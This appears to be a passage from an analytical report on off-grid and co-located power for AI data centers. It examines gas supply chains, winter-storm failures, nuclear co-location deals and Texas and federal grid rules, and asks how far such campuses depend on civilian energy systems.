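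That figure is also much higher than the 2 GW that Lawson and colleagues cite for mid-2026. Cleanview also reported 2 GW in June, for four data centers built in the previous 18 months, and expected 3 GW by the end of the year. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Even doubling 2 GW gives only 4 GW, so this growth explains only part of the difference. New plants may account for the rest, or the new tracker may count more of each plant's capacity, since it lists the maximum output of every generator separately from the power the plant can reliably deliver.

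The COMPASS Research Consortium estimates that US data-center capacity was about 54 GW in 2024, and it has grown a lot since then. The 4.9 GW of on-site gas is therefore less than a tenth of the total. The fully off-grid share is even smaller because some of those sites also have a grid connection.

### Who is counting?

Most of the organizations publishing these counts have a commercial interest in the subject. SemiAnalysis, which employs Holbrook and colleagues, sells access to the database behind its 75 GW figure. It also takes pride in having predicted the on-site gas boom early, so it has a reason to present the trend as large and real. Cleanview sells its project tracker and gains customers from interest in the subject, but it has also published some of the best evidence that individual projects are stalled.

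BloombergNEF sells research to the energy industry. Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned its November report, which argues for faster grid connections to limit emissions. A large pipeline of private gas plants makes that argument more urgent. However, BloombergNEF treats its total as a measure of potential scale rather than a forecast.

These interests are a reason for more caution with forecasts than with counts of running plants, which anyone can check against satellite images. SemiAnalysis and Cleanview compete for some of the same customers, so it's reassuring that their numbers for what is operating are compatible.

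About 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation, according to Cleanview's founder, quoted in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At that rate, roughly 35, 50 or 57 GW of the planned data-center capacity would be built, depending on which of the three counts is used. The historical rate comes mostly from plants that planned to sell power to the public. The rate for data-center plants could be higher, because their customers are rich and in a hurry, or lower, because a plant with one customer has no buyer if that customer leaves.

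In June, Cleanview expected between 5 and 13 GW of behind-the-meter data-center capacity by the end of 2027, depending on delays. The speed of construction since then makes 5 GW look too low. A SemiAnalysis forecast by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues is much more optimistic about on-site power, expecting it to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. That forecast depends on AI companies continuing to spend at today's pace, and on gas equipment, permits and skilled workers all being available on time.

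### Four campuses and their grid links

The Vantage site in Virginia had no working grid supply when Cleanview described it in June 2026. It got all its power from its eight turbines, which run day and night within a few hundred feet of some homes. Vantage plans to connect to the grid when the utility is ready.

OpenAI's Shackelford County campus is a far larger example. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues described it as off-grid and about to start operating. At full size, it would have more IT power than any AI campus on Epoch AI's list in late 2026.

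Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus for OpenAI, has both a grid connection and its own gas plant. The COMPASS Research Consortium lists the plant at 360 MW. The campus had 824 MW of IT power in late 2026, or about 990 MW with a 20 percent allowance for cooling, so the plant could supply just over a third of that. If the Texas grid failed, most of the campus would have to switch to other backup power or shut down.

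Other projects in the state have similar proportions. The consortium lists a planned 2,000 MW campus in Caldwell County with 360 MW of gas generation and a 1,000 MW campus in Ector County with 250 MW. Such sites would depend mostly on the grid unless they added much more generation, though news stories often describe them, accurately, as building their own power.

Sparks reverses the arrangement at a small scale, with its own solar panels and batteries as the main supply and the grid as backup.

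These cases make the number of campuses with on-site power plants a poor measure of separability. A campus can have hundreds of megawatts of its own generation and still lose power when the city does, and one that is off-grid today may have a utility connection in two years.

### A bridge to the grid

Most on-site plants are meant to supply power temporarily, until the data center gets a grid connection, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Latitude Media reported in February 2026 that the bank Jefferies had found only a handful of developers attempting sites with no grid connection, since connecting to the grid is cheaper and more reliable.

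Jefferies estimates that the bridge could last up to ten years, because a piston engine can run for 40,000 to 80,000 hours before its first major overhaul. It calculates that an engine running at 80 percent of capacity would take more than 11 years to reach that overhaul, but this assumes the full 80,000 hours. An engine that needs the overhaul at 40,000 hours would reach it in less than six years.

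Temporary plants may also become permanent. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that once a company has paid for a gas plant, it may be cheaper to keep running it than to stop when the grid connection arrives. Mississippi let xAI run turbines at a site near Memphis for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, and in March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent 1,200 MW plant there with 41 turbines.

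What happens to the generators after the grid connection arrives matters a great deal for separability:

- If the owner keeps running them as the main supply, the grid becomes a backup. The campus can separate from a failing grid, but the public system may have to supply the whole load at short notice when the plant fails.
- If the owner keeps them as backup, the campus draws on the grid every day but can outlast a long blackout, because gas generators with a working pipeline don't run out of stored fuel as diesel generators do.
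- If the owner sells them or moves them to another site, the campus loses its independence completely.

The last outcome is quite likely. Jefferies expects a second-hand market in this equipment as sites connect to the grid, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also mention moving generators to the next project. If its owner also chose not to install diesel generators, a campus that was fully independent of its neighbors during construction could then depend more on the grid than an ordinary cloud data center does.

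Some developers plan from the start to use the grid as backup. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect 99 or 99.9 percent availability on their own, and 99.9 or 99.99 percent once they connect. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent cuts expected outage time from almost nine hours a year to less than one. To get the same improvement off-grid, an owner would have to pay for more spare machines and protect against failures that affect all of them at once, so off-grid owners have a permanent incentive to connect.

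A few campuses are meant to stay off the grid. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta designed one in Ohio never to connect to PJM's grid, though it is inside PJM's territory. Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. An owner who expects to be off-grid for many years has little reason to buy a second set of generators for backup, since each megawatt costs around a million dollars and the main plant already has spares.

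Any figure for off-grid computing needs a date, because projects that start off-grid may connect later. In West Texas, Liberty Energy and its partner plan to start a project with more than 300 MW of their own generation in late 2027 and may add a grid connection in 2028. If they do, the project would count as separate from the public grid for perhaps a year.

### Texas and Ireland

Texas is the easiest US state to build off-grid in because it has cheap gas, fast standard permits and little federal involvement in pipelines that stay within the state. Holbrook and colleagues expect Texas to have more behind-the-meter generation for data centers than any other state.

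Texas's rules for grid customers also encourage developers to stay off the grid. Under Senate Bill 6, a large new customer pays at least $100,000 for an initial study and then pays for the transmission upgrades it needs, according to the COMPASS Research Consortium. It also has to accept power cuts in an emergency. A developer that never connects avoids these costs and the wait to connect.

However, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, formerly a supporter of data centers, imposed a moratorium on building new ones in August 2026 after complaints about their use of water and power, Oil & Gas Watch reports. It isn't clear how far the moratorium affects off-grid projects or those that had already started.

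Ireland has almost the opposite policy. In December 2025 its energy regulator began to require new data centers to provide their own generation or storage, on site or nearby. That capacity must participate in the public electricity market, so a plant that serves only the company's own servers doesn't satisfy the rule. BloombergNEF expects the policy to encourage investment in gas, but developers must also match 80 percent of their yearly demand with additional renewable energy. For a data center with a constant load of 100 MW, that is about 700 GWh a year, the output of roughly 270 MW of wind turbines running at an average of 30 percent of capacity.

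The two approaches lead to different results in the cases that matter for civilians. For example, two 100 MW data centers could each have a 120 MW gas plant, with the Texas site off-grid and the Irish site following the new policy.

| What happens | Off-grid site in Texas | Grid-connected site in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| The region runs short of electricity | The plant can't help, but the site adds no demand | The plant can supply the public market |
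| The site's own plant fails | The servers use backup power or stop; homes notice nothing | The site may draw up to 100 MW from the grid |
| The data center is destroyed but its plant survives | The plant has no customer and no line to anyone else | The plant can go on supplying homes |
| The public grid goes dark | The servers keep running | The servers keep running on the plant only if it can operate as an island |

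The Texas site is more separable, but Irish households benefit more from the data center's power plant. A regulator who cares mainly about keeping homes supplied in a shortage could reasonably prefer the Irish arrangement.

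## Does an off-grid gas plant still share fuel and equipment with the public?

An off-grid gas plant typically gets its fuel from the same wells, processing plants and pipelines that supply the public. Only the last few miles of pipe are usually separate. Some of the shared equipment runs on grid electricity, so a blackout can disrupt an off-grid data center's gas supply.

### From the well to the engine

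FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry into the Texas freeze, includes a guide to the gas system. The table follows the gas to an off-grid campus:

| Stage | What happens there | Who else depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wells and gathering lines | Gas comes up, often with oil and water, and small pipes collect it | Everyone who buys gas from that field |
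| Processing plant | Equipment removes water and liquids such as propane | The same buyers |
| Transmission pipeline and compressors | Compressors push the gas over long distances | Gas utilities, public power plants, factories |
| Underground storage | Old gas fields and salt caverns hold gas for periods of high demand | The same customers |
| Branch line to the campus | Gas leaves the main pipeline | Often nobody |

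Homes get their gas from a different branch, which leaves the main pipeline at a measuring station called a citygate and feeds the local utility's network. Some data centers may share part of that network, since S&P Global's *Gas utilities in the US advance data center deals* (2025) reports that local gas utilities have begun signing contracts to fuel on-site generators.

Unlike power lines, pipelines provide some storage because they hold gas under pressure, and operators can add extra before a storm. A plant can therefore often keep running for a while after gas production falls.

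### How much gas does a 1,000 MW campus burn?

Holbrook and colleagues describe a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day at a Texas campus, enough to run about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, 1,000 MW needs 200 million cubic feet a day. The rate is plausible because a cubic foot of gas contains about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the engines would be turning about 40 percent of the heat into electricity.

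If the 1,000 MW covers only the computers, cooling and other equipment raise the requirement to between 240 and 300 million cubic feet.

The average US home with gas heating uses roughly 60,000 cubic feet of gas a year, or about 164 a day, so the 1,000 MW campus burns as much gas in a year as about 1.2 million homes. On a bitterly cold day, the same home might burn 800 cubic feet, and the campus's daily 200 million cubic feet would supply only 250,000 homes. The cold-day comparison is more useful for judging a winter shortage.

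A campus that uses 200 million cubic feet of gas a day accounts for only about 0.2 percent of US consumption, which GTI Energy's *Maintaining Reliability of Energy Systems with Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2026) puts at about 91.4 billion cubic feet a day. But its share of the gas on the one or two pipelines that supply it can be far larger.

### Who loses gas first in a shortage?

Interstate pipeline companies mostly sell transport, so a power plant usually needs one contract for the gas and another for its delivery. A customer with a firm delivery contract pays to reserve space in the pipeline, whether or not it uses the space. A customer with an interruptible contract pays only for the gas it ships, but the pipeline carries that gas only when there is room.

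Pipeline companies build mainly for customers with firm contracts, while many public power plants rely on non-firm ones. In a cold spell, those plants often lose their gas supply so that homes can keep their heating.

A practical reason to protect homes first is that when a gas network loses pressure, workers have to visit every house and relight the pilot lights. An electric utility can restore a whole neighborhood after a power cut by reconnecting one circuit.

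An off-grid campus with an interruptible contract would probably lose its gas before nearby homes did. A firm contract protects the campus better, but it can leave less gas for public power plants.

Suppose a pipeline can bring 1,000 million cubic feet of gas a day into a region. Gas utilities have reserved 700 million for the coldest days, and public power plants use the unreserved 300 million, enough for 1,500 MW. A new 1,000 MW off-grid campus then signs a firm contract for 200 million. On the coldest days, that leaves 100 million for the public plants, which cuts the generation they can supply to the grid by 1,000 MW, to 500 MW.

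If the campus instead pays to expand the pipeline by 200 million cubic feet a day, the public plants can still get their 300 million. So whether an off-grid campus harms electricity customers in a cold snap can depend on whether it reserves existing pipeline space or pays to add more.

Even customers with firm contracts can lose gas. The contracts excuse the pipeline company from delivering in certain emergencies, and some pipeline operators cut deliveries to firm customers during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

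### How the Texas freeze spread between gas and electricity

During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas and power failures made each other worse. Cold weather froze wells and power plants. With less gas arriving, more plants stopped, and ERCOT had to shed load to prevent a complete blackout. Some of the circuits that utilities switched off supplied gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the gas supply further. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed had no protection from load shedding.

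At the worst point, ERCOT was shedding 20,000 MW of load. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 people died. Texas gas production fell to 70 percent below its January average.

Freezing and bad weather reduced the gas supply more than power cuts did. They caused 58 percent of the fall in production across the affected region, counting wells that companies shut as a precaution and sites that crews could not reach on icy roads. Loss of electricity caused 21.5 or 23.5 percent (the inquiry gives both figures), and part of that loss came from storm damage to power lines. Load shedding worsened a gas shortage that had already started. Sixty percent of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had failed or cut output before any load shedding began.

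Texas has since passed a law that requires regulators to identify critical gas facilities and requires companies to prepare them for cold weather. Haynes Strader of the developer Skybox Datacenters argues in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers* that the state has fixed the problem by treating power plants as critical infrastructure. That probably helps, but gas wells can still freeze even when they have power.

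### A close call in New York

Winter Storm Elliott covered a much larger area. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports that 90,500 MW of generation had failed at the same time at the storm's worst point. US gas production fell by 16 percent, with the steepest declines in the Marcellus and Utica shale fields in the Northeast, where NERC reports drops of 23 and 54 percent. Grid operators in the Southeast shed more than 5,400 MW of load.

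Power cuts again affected the gas system. Eight of the 15 pipeline companies in the inquiry reported a total of 53 power losses at their facilities (Concentric Energy Advisors, 2024).

Con Edison, which supplies gas to Manhattan and the Bronx, found dangerously low pressure on every interstate pipeline it uses. It kept its network running partly with its own store of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a compact liquid. It estimated that restoring service after a complete failure would have taken months. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, said in a statement published by FERC (2023) that New York City would very likely have lost some gas service if the weather had not warmed on Christmas Day.

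### Which findings apply to an off-grid campus?

Frozen wells would affect an off-grid campus just as they affect a public power plant. The campus's own generators could freeze too. In 2021, freezing at power plants caused 44 percent of generator failures, more than gas shortages did. In 81 percent of these freezing failures, the temperature was above the minimum the unit was supposedly designed to withstand, so an owner's assurance that a plant can handle the cold is weak evidence.

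A public blackout could also stop gas from reaching the campus. If upstream compressors or processing plants run on grid electricity and have no backup, gas pressure may fall hours after the blackout starts. The campus may therefore be able to keep running only until the gas in the pipeline runs low.

When an off-grid gas plant fails, its data center loses power but the public grid loses no generation. The campus also burns less gas, which leaves more for other users. By contrast, when a public gas plant stopped in 2021, ERCOT had less electricity for homes and had to shed more load.

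The same would be true if an attack destroyed the campus and left the pipeline intact. About 200 million cubic feet of gas a day would become available to other customers. The pipeline operator would have to rebalance its system, but it would usually have much longer to do so than a grid operator has after a sudden loss of load, because pipelines store gas.

Both inquiries concern extreme cold, when homes need the most gas. A pipeline failure in July would leave more gas for power plants than one in winter, because few people are heating their homes. But a fuel-supply strategist at PJM, quoted in Argus' *Regular demand peaks hinder gas-power reliability* (2026), calls spring and autumn "just as risky" as summer and winter because operators traditionally do maintenance then.

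### Can a campus make its fuel supply independent?

Developers have several ways to protect a campus from losing its gas. The main difficulty is the amount of fuel involved. One day at 1,000 MW takes roughly:

| Fuel | Amount for one day |
|---|---|
| Pipeline gas | 200 million cubic feet |
| LNG | 9,400 cubic meters, or almost four Olympic swimming pools |
| Compressed gas by road | 500 trailers carrying 400,000 cubic feet each |
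| Diesel | 6 million liters, or about 180 tanker loads |

**A dedicated pipeline** normally separates a plant's gas supply from the public's only on the last stretch of the route. Holbrook and colleagues report that one Texas developer has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. With such a line, the plant doesn't compete for space on a neighbor's branch, but its gas still comes from shared wells and a shared main pipeline. The line can also be slow to build. The pipeline for Project Jupiter in New Mexico was due in August 2026, but its route still lacked approval when that date passed.

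Two separate gas feeds help when one pipeline breaks, but not when a regional shortage cuts off both. Suppose each feed is unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the failures are unrelated, both feeds are out at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. But if half of each feed's failures come from regional shortages that affect both, the campus has no gas for about 22 hours a year. Con Edison has had low pressure on all its pipelines at once, so this is a realistic concern.

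LNG stored on site is the best protection against a regional gas shortage. ERCOT's load shedding in 2021 lasted nearly three days, and running 1,000 MW for that long would take about 28,000 cubic meters of LNG. The owner would need a very large tank and would have to fill it before the shortage began. A smaller tank could keep part of the campus running or give operators time to save their work and shut down.

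Dual-fuel engines can switch from gas to oil, but then the campus needs oil deliveries during the same emergency as everyone else. New York's grid planners already account for this problem in their model of winter power supply, which includes possible difficulty getting either fuel, including delays in refilling oil tanks (ICF, *Winter Fuel Constraints Final Report*, 2026).

Trucked gas is mostly useful while a campus waits for its pipeline. A 50 MW first phase would need about 25 trailers a day, which is manageable, but a 1,000 MW campus would need one every three minutes. Icy roads like those that kept crews from reaching gas wells in 2021 could also stop the trailers.

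All five measures can make the data center more reliable, but they don't all help the public. Stored LNG lets the data center stop taking pipeline gas during a shortage, which leaves more for homes and public power plants. A second firm pipeline contract could leave them with less.

### What does data-center demand do to other gas users?

Data centers are still a small part of US gas demand. PwC's *Adapting domestic gas infrastructure to meet AI's energy demand* forecasts that AI data centers will use 5.8 billion cubic feet a day in its base case, which is 2.6 times the current level and about 6 percent of today's total US gas consumption. PwC assumes a 72 percent chance that announced data centers get built, which looks high given how many projects have stalled.

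Analysts expect data centers to tighten gas supplies over the next five years, but much less than LNG exports will (Staines 2025, *Data centers to lift US gas demand, but LNG looms larger*).

The local effects could be larger. Argus reports that data-center operators are racing to secure firm supplies from the Marcellus and Utica fields, which had the steepest production declines during Winter Storm Elliott. Their demand is also encouraging companies to build pipelines, which could help other customers if the new lines have spare capacity.

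Pipeline space was already scarce in the Northeast during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. A study described by Utility Dive estimates that building four pipelines that were delayed or canceled would have cut average monthly winter gas prices at major northeastern trading hubs by 10 to 20 percent. Some manufacturers had supply interruptions of up to a week during Fern, according to American Energy Alliance (2026), an advocacy group citing The Wall Street Journal. A large new customer with a firm contract would worsen such shortages unless pipeline capacity also grew, though this evidence doesn't show that data centers caused them.

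### Water, turbines and transformers

An off-grid campus may also share a water supply with its neighbors. How much water the power plant needs depends on its design. Piston engines with radiators use very little. Some turbines need a constant supply of water to reduce air pollution, and large plants that add a steam turbine can lose a lot through evaporation unless they use air cooling. The data center's cooling may also need water.

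City water systems need electricity for their pumps. Millions of people lost water service during the 2021 freeze, so a campus that relied on city water for cooling might have had to shut down even with its own power plant running.

Off-grid developers also compete with utilities for equipment. A utility that lost a gas turbine today would face the same wait until after 2030, unless it found a used one or bought another customer's place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues cite one place that sold for 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included. They estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing can earn up to $100 billion a year, while its power plant costs about $5 billion. Even if the revenue estimate is several times too high, AI companies can afford to outbid most utilities.

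Data centers that buy piston engines compete less with utilities for equipment, because few utilities want these engines. Manufacturers are also expanding quickly. INNIO, for example, plans to raise its yearly output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030.

An off-grid campus still needs transformers and switchgear to distribute power among its buildings. Enlit World's *Why AI Data Centres Are Turning to Off-Grid Gas Solutions* (2026) lists transformers among equipment already in short supply. But much of the equipment an off-grid campus buys is medium-voltage, while a utility repairing a major substation needs large high-voltage transformers. A campus with no transmission connection may need fewer of these than a grid-supplied one, so going off-grid could slightly ease the shortage of the transformers that matter most for restoring power to a city.

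## What changes when a data center is attached to a nuclear or gas plant that serves the public?

A data center attached to an existing power plant can get electricity sooner, but it is rarely independent of the public grid. The plant normally stays connected to the grid, and other customers lose whatever output the data center takes. In some of the best-known nuclear deals, including contracts signed by Amazon and Microsoft, the reactor supplies the public grid and the data centers draw from that grid, with no lasting physical attachment between them.

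### What each arrangement separates

A technology company can get nuclear power in three ways. It can sign a contract with a reactor's owner and take electricity from the public grid, connect a campus directly to a plant that already serves the public, or pay for a new reactor. In the table, the new reactor and its campus are assumed to be off-grid, which is the best case for separability.

| What the campus and city may share | Contract over the public grid | Direct supply from an existing plant | New off-grid reactor |
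|---|---|---|---|
| Wires and substations | Shared | Partly separate | Separate |
| Frequency and voltage | Shared | Shared while the plant is on the grid | Separate |
| Generating capacity | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Fuel | Shared | Separate from gas pipelines if the plant is nuclear | Separate from gas pipelines |
| Computing services | Shared | Shared | Shared |

A new reactor would make a data center's power supply more separate from civilian energy systems than the off-grid gas plants that developers are building now. One load of fuel lasts a large reactor 18 to 24 months, so a frozen gas field or a broken pipeline wouldn't stop it.

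### Amazon at Susquehanna, Microsoft at Crane

Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was originally meant to take its power directly from the plant. Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, sold Amazon the site in 2024, when it was already connected to the plant and planned for 960 MW. Later that year FERC rejected an agreement that would have let the campus take more power directly, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*.

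Under the companies' revised arrangement, Talen will supply up to 1,920 MW through 2042 and expects to reach the full amount by 2032 at the latest, according to RTTNews' *Talen Energy Expands Nuclear Partnership with Amazon*. BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon* explains that the plant will send this power to PJM's grid. The companies planned to move the existing campus to grid supply in spring 2026, while the plant was refueling. After the move, the campus will still need backup power whenever the public grid fails, even though it is next to a nuclear plant.

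Microsoft's deal relied on the public grid from the start. In 2024 it agreed to buy power for 20 years from the Crane Clean Energy Center, the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. (The 1979 accident happened at the plant's other reactor.) Constellation, the owner, closed the 835 MW reactor in 2019 and expects to restart it in 2027. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review in September 2026, but Constellation was still seeking an exemption and three license amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

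Crane also needs capacity on the public network, and PJM found that the upgrades needed to deliver all of the plant's power might not be finished until after 2030. In June, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of capacity rights to Crane from two units at its Eddystone plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). These rights entitle a plant to use the network at peak times. The Eddystone units were due to close in 2025, but federal emergency orders have kept them available. If they close when the orders end, replacing them with Crane will add only 75 MW to the region's generating capacity, before accounting for the power Microsoft's data centers use.

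Other nuclear contracts also differ in how much they add to the public supply:

- Google's 20-year contract supports 890 MW of extra output at 11 existing reactors, according to Patel (2026), in *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*.
- Amazon's contract at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland supports another 190 MW and a longer operating life, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026).
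- Vistra expects to start delivering the existing output of its Perry plant under contract in December 2026, but the extra capacity there won't begin to arrive until 2031, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*.

A contract for a plant's existing output adds no power supply unless the plant would otherwise have closed. If a company builds 500 MW of data centers and buys 500 MW from a reactor that was going to run anyway, 500 MW less is available to other customers.

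### What Freestone leaves for the public

In May 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) let a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County directly supply a 760 MW data center physically attached to it. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) sets out the terms. The developer, CyrusOne, plans two phases of 380 MW each, according to Bloomberg's *Constellation Energy Rises After CyrusOne Texas Freestone Deal* (2026).

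With both phases at full load, the plant has 1,099 − 760 = 339 MW left for the public, or 31 percent of its capacity. ERCOT reckons that 1 MW serves about 250 homes at peak times, which gives the last column below:

| Situation, with the plant at full output | Power for the public | Homes it could serve at peak |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | 1,099 MW | about 275,000 |
| First phase at full load | 719 MW | about 180,000 |
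| Both phases at full load | 339 MW | about 85,000 |
| Both phases off the plant's supply after an ERCOT instruction | 1,099 MW | about 275,000 |

Constellation, which owns the plant through its Calpine business, announced that the plant would continue to supply the regional grid. With the data center at full load, however, that supply would be less than a third of what the plant can provide today.

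The campus takes enough power for 190,000 homes, but this won't necessarily cause a blackout, because other plants can make up the difference when they have spare capacity. An ordinary 760 MW data center elsewhere on the Texas grid would use just as much public supply. Co-location differs in that the campus may be able to start before anyone has built a replacement plant.

If the plant failed and the campus drew all its power from the grid, the grid would lose 339 MW of supply and gain 760 MW of demand. This combined change of 1,099 MW is the same as losing the whole plant before the data center existed. If the campus instead switched to its own backup power, the grid would lose only the 339 MW. Limiting how much power the campus can draw from the grid therefore protects the public from most of the effect, provided the campus's backup works.

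### Does 30 minutes' notice protect homes?

The PUCT's approval requires that, within 30 minutes of an ERCOT instruction, the data center reduce its load or switch to backup generators and the plant return its full output to the grid.

ERCOT normally sends both companies a notice to get ready, then the instruction, and finally a message allowing normal operation to resume. The power plant doesn't have to start up or change its output. As the campus uses less, more of the plant's electricity goes to the public.

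A half-hour response is fast enough for a forecast shortage, but too slow to stop the fall in frequency when a large power plant fails without warning. After such a failure, the campus's 760 MW could still help operators rebuild their reserves and reconnect customers.

The condition also depends on the plant being able to run. If a freeze cut Freestone's output to 500 MW, ERCOT could recover only 500 MW from it. Disconnecting the campus would still help, because it would otherwise use all 500 MW and might need more from the grid.

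### One wind farm, two data centers

A Texas case decided in July 2026 concerned how much load a co-located site has to give up. The PUCT had already let the 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County supply a 265 MW data center, and the developers wanted to attach a second one of 260 MW. ERCOT asked for both to disconnect in an emergency, a total of 525.5 MW by its count, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*.

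The developers called this double counting. They argued that the law lets regulators recover the generating capacity that co-location takes from the public, and that the wind farm has only 265.5 MW to recover. ERCOT replied that companies could otherwise pair a huge data center with a token generator and keep most of the data center's load running in an emergency.

The numbers support ERCOT. If only the first data center disconnects while the wind farm is at full output, the second still uses 260 MW and the public gets 5.5 MW. If both disconnect, the public gets all 265.5 MW. The PUCT used the same reasoning when it sided with ERCOT.

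It also rejected the developers' objection that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and cause data loss, treating this as a commercial risk they had accepted in return for a faster connection. But it agreed that ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' warning when practicable. The companies must ask for a review of the conditions after three to five years.

The rule also has a drawback for the grid. The PUCT barred the second data center from ERCOT programs that pay customers to reduce demand. One of the companies argued, reasonably, that this deprives ERCOT of flexible load when the grid is under stress. A data center with nothing to gain from cutting its load early may wait until ERCOT orders it to.

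Chris Talley of the firm GridTracker told Utility Dive that co-location in Texas now essentially requires enough backup power to run the whole load for a meaningful time, though he called this an untested assumption. The campus that Amazon and Vistra have applied to build beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant could test it. The 30-minute rule suits reactors in one respect, because they run best at constant output and the rule changes only where the power goes.

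### Who loses supply, and who pays for the grid?

Developers like co-location mainly because it is fast. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) report in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* that a campus beside a running plant can avoid years of waiting for new generators to join PJM's grid. They also report that PJM expects 2 to 3 GW of new supply a year, against 5 to 7 GW of new data-center load. On those figures, the gap widens by 2 to 5 GW every year, and attaching data centers to existing plants does not narrow it.

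The other objection is that a co-located campus may pay little toward a network it still relies on. The utilities Exelon and FirstEnergy told FERC that other customers would subsidize such campuses. FERC accepted that co-located data centers must pay for what they use, but rejected the utilities' view that all such data centers should buy full network service.

FERC's rules for PJM, which it set out in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, let a campus buy full network service, reserve a fixed amount of firm service, or take non-firm service that PJM can interrupt.

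For example, a 1,000 MW campus might reserve 200 MW of firm transmission. If its power plant failed, it could draw 200 MW from the grid and would have to cover the other 800 MW itself. It would pay for 200 MW of transmission but for balancing and black start on the full 1,000 MW, because it relies on those services even when its own plant supplies the energy.

According to Wilson and colleagues, a campus loses its transmission agreement if it ignores two instructions to cut its load or if its control equipment malfunctions a second time.

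The order also protects the network when an existing plant starts serving a data center. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, the plant's owner must pay for the necessary grid upgrades and can't withdraw its capacity from the public until they are in service. New lines can bring in power from farther away, but they don't replace the generation the public loses.

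PJM proposed to start these services in June 2029, and FERC asked PJM to justify that date and consider offering some of them earlier.

FERC has been less willing to let PJM cut off data centers that don't bring new generation. In October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan to do this, finding that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Texas can act more easily because ERCOT's grid, unlike PJM's, lies within one state, whose commission regulates both the grid operator and the utilities.

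Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's order to PJM, part of its wider review of large loads, also leaves open who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. Under its proposal, PJM would study new power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could make it easier to see whether a new campus has enough generation to match its demand.

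Texas has tightened some rules and relaxed others. In September the PUCT dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave data centers more time to start operating, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). White & Case describes Governor Abbott's August "moratorium" as an audit of data centers waiting to connect, which delayed ERCOT's studies but set no new rules.

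The latest Texas decision adds a new plant rather than taking supply from an existing one. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has approved a $500 million gas plant that El Paso Electric will build for a Meta data center, and Meta must pay all the costs, according to *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant to serve Meta* (Walton, 2026). The plant will run off-grid from 2027 but may connect to the grid later. If it does, the public would gain access to a plant Meta paid for, but the data center might also start to rely on the grid.

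### Why a reactor is hard to separate from the grid

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. This heat is about 6 percent of full power after one second, 1 percent after an hour and 0.4 percent after a day, according to a standard approximation. Crane's reactor produces about 2,570 MW of heat when running, so it would produce roughly 150 MW just after a shutdown, 26 MW an hour later and 11 MW the next day. Most existing reactors need electric pumps to remove that heat.

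Once the reactor has stopped, the electricity for those pumps normally comes from outside the plant. The NRC's General Design Criterion 17 requires a plant to have its own emergency power system and two physically independent circuits from the transmission network. The agency's station blackout rule requires a plant to keep its fuel cool for a set time, commonly four or eight hours, if it loses both the outside supply and the emergency generators.

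An owner can't simply disconnect an existing reactor from the public grid and dedicate it to a data center, because that would remove one of the main power supplies for the plant's safety systems.

A direct connection is also unlikely to keep a data center running through a regional blackout, because most US reactors shut down when they lose the grid. Nine US reactors shut down automatically in the August 2003 blackout, according to the joint US–Canadian inquiry. Four reactors in Ontario disconnected from the grid but kept running at reduced power, ready to supply it again within hours. Some designs can do this, but a data center beside a typical US reactor would probably need backup power at the same time as the nearby city.

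The worst case at a nuclear plant is a meltdown, which is much more serious than a blackout. At Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and a tsunami then disabled most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

Losing outside power doesn't usually lead to a nuclear accident. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine lost all outside power at least ten times between 2022 and late 2025, once for about a month, according to the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency. Emergency diesel generators kept the fuel cool each time. The reactors had also been shut down for long periods, so they were producing far less heat than a reactor that has just stopped. The agency still counts secure outside power among its seven basic conditions for nuclear safety in a war.

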